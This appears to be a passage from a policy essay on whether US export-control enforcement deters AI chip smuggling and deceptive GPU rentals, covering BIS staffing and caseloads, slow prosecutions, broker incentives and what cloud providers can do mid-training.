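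In 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues published an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, some of whom received letters threatening an audit. The letters made people report more income. Evasion was close to zero for income that employers or banks also reported to the tax authority, but substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. If tenants behave similarly, they will be more truthful about facts that a provider can check against someone else's records.

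Evidence on companies is less clear. A 2016 review of research on corporate crime, by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, found that combinations of measures, such as inspections and penalties, deterred offending better than single measures. In US export controls, penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed, according to *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Civil and criminal penalties in BIS's cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025.

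The chance of a liar being caught may also have increased, since indictments rose from 112 to 162 over the same period, but nobody can tell without knowing how many violations there were.

### How much BIS can investigate

Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the agency's enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle". The enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions for fiscal year 2026, with 25 officials stationed abroad. For 2027, the administration requested $301 million and 669 positions, with 65 officials abroad. It requested $450 million for BIS as a whole, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027 impacting export controls enforcement*. Even if Congress approves the increases, new agents would need time to learn the work.

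Each enforcement agent was handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads when BIS (2025) submitted its previous budget request. An agent who works 220 days a year and divides that time equally among all 45 has less than five days for each. That might be enough to check a company registry and interview one person, but not to trace a chain of shell companies through three countries.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that fines would cover the cost of additional agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). This is plausible for cases like Cadence, or Applied Materials, which agreed to pay $252 million over exports to China worth half that amount. It is much less plausible for a front company with no money. If BIS judged its agents by the money they brought in, the agents would have a reason to avoid investigating the tenants most likely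 to lie.

The November 2026 rule adds a new kind of investigation to this workload. An agent looking into a rental may need login records from Malaysia, payment records from Singapore and a witness in China. Twenty-five officials abroad can gather little of this evidence unless local governments help.

### Weeks to train, years to charge

English allegedly signed the first certification in October 2023, and prosecutors charged the three defendants about 29 months later, in March 2026. In that time, a developer could complete more than 30 training runs of 26 days each. The Super Micro scheme also allegedly began in October 2023, and those charges also came in March 2026. Liaw's trial should begin in March 2027, nearly three and a half years after the scheme allegedly began.

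These delays are normal. A defense lawyer told Gerut that most export investigations take years, so current investigations may not lead to charges for several more years.

Yuan's case moved faster. Fox alleges that Yuan joined the conspiracy around May 21, 2025, and filed the complaint about six months later. Agents had already found the chips in a warehouse, so they could watch people try to get them back. Six months is still nearly seven times as long as the 26-day run.

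Delay also weakens deterrence, because people give less weight to distant losses. If the broker in the example discounts the future at 10% a year, a $20 million loss in two and a half years counts as about $15.8 million today, and the break-even chance rises from 20% to 24%. A broker who expects to have closed the company by then may discount the loss much more.

Some defendants may never face trial. The December 2026 indictment added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen who allegedly used several companies as fronts for server orders. Two of the three current defendants, Shao and Chang, are at large, and the third, Liaw, is awaiting trial, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

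### Whether punishment comes too late

Prosecution does not take a trained model out of use. The developer can copy the weights within hours and use them for years, even if the broker or the nominee director goes to prison. If the model could help someone build a weapon, a conviction three years later would do little to reduce the danger.

Supporters can reply that brokers tend to try again. English allegedly tried a new buyer within months of the failed order, and Shao had several companies available. In announcing the Florida charges, a senior official said the Justice Department aimed at "disrupting these kinds of black markets", according to the department's *US citizens and Chinese nationals arrested exporting artificial intelligence technology*. If charges take 29 months, a broker who arranges three rentals a year will already have completed about seven, but the charges may still prevent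 later ones.

How much this achieves depends on how easily someone else can take over. A broker who knows friendly suppliers, willing buyers and a discreet shipping company may be hard to replace, but a nominee director is not. Greg Thomas, whose company monitors gray markets for chips, told Gerut that "the money is just too good", which suggests new people will keep entering the business. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly they do.

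Prosecutors can also sometimes act before the harm is done, because the law covers attempts and conspiracies. In the Thailand case, Nvidia said the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us", according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. The charges came long after the orders had failed, but they did not depend on a successful delivery.

In a rental, the provider can often act sooner than a prosecutor. If the provider discovers in the second week of a 26-day training run that the tenant lied about its client, it can close the account while the model is only half trained. It should also keep the declaration form, payment records and login records, because investigators may need them two years later.
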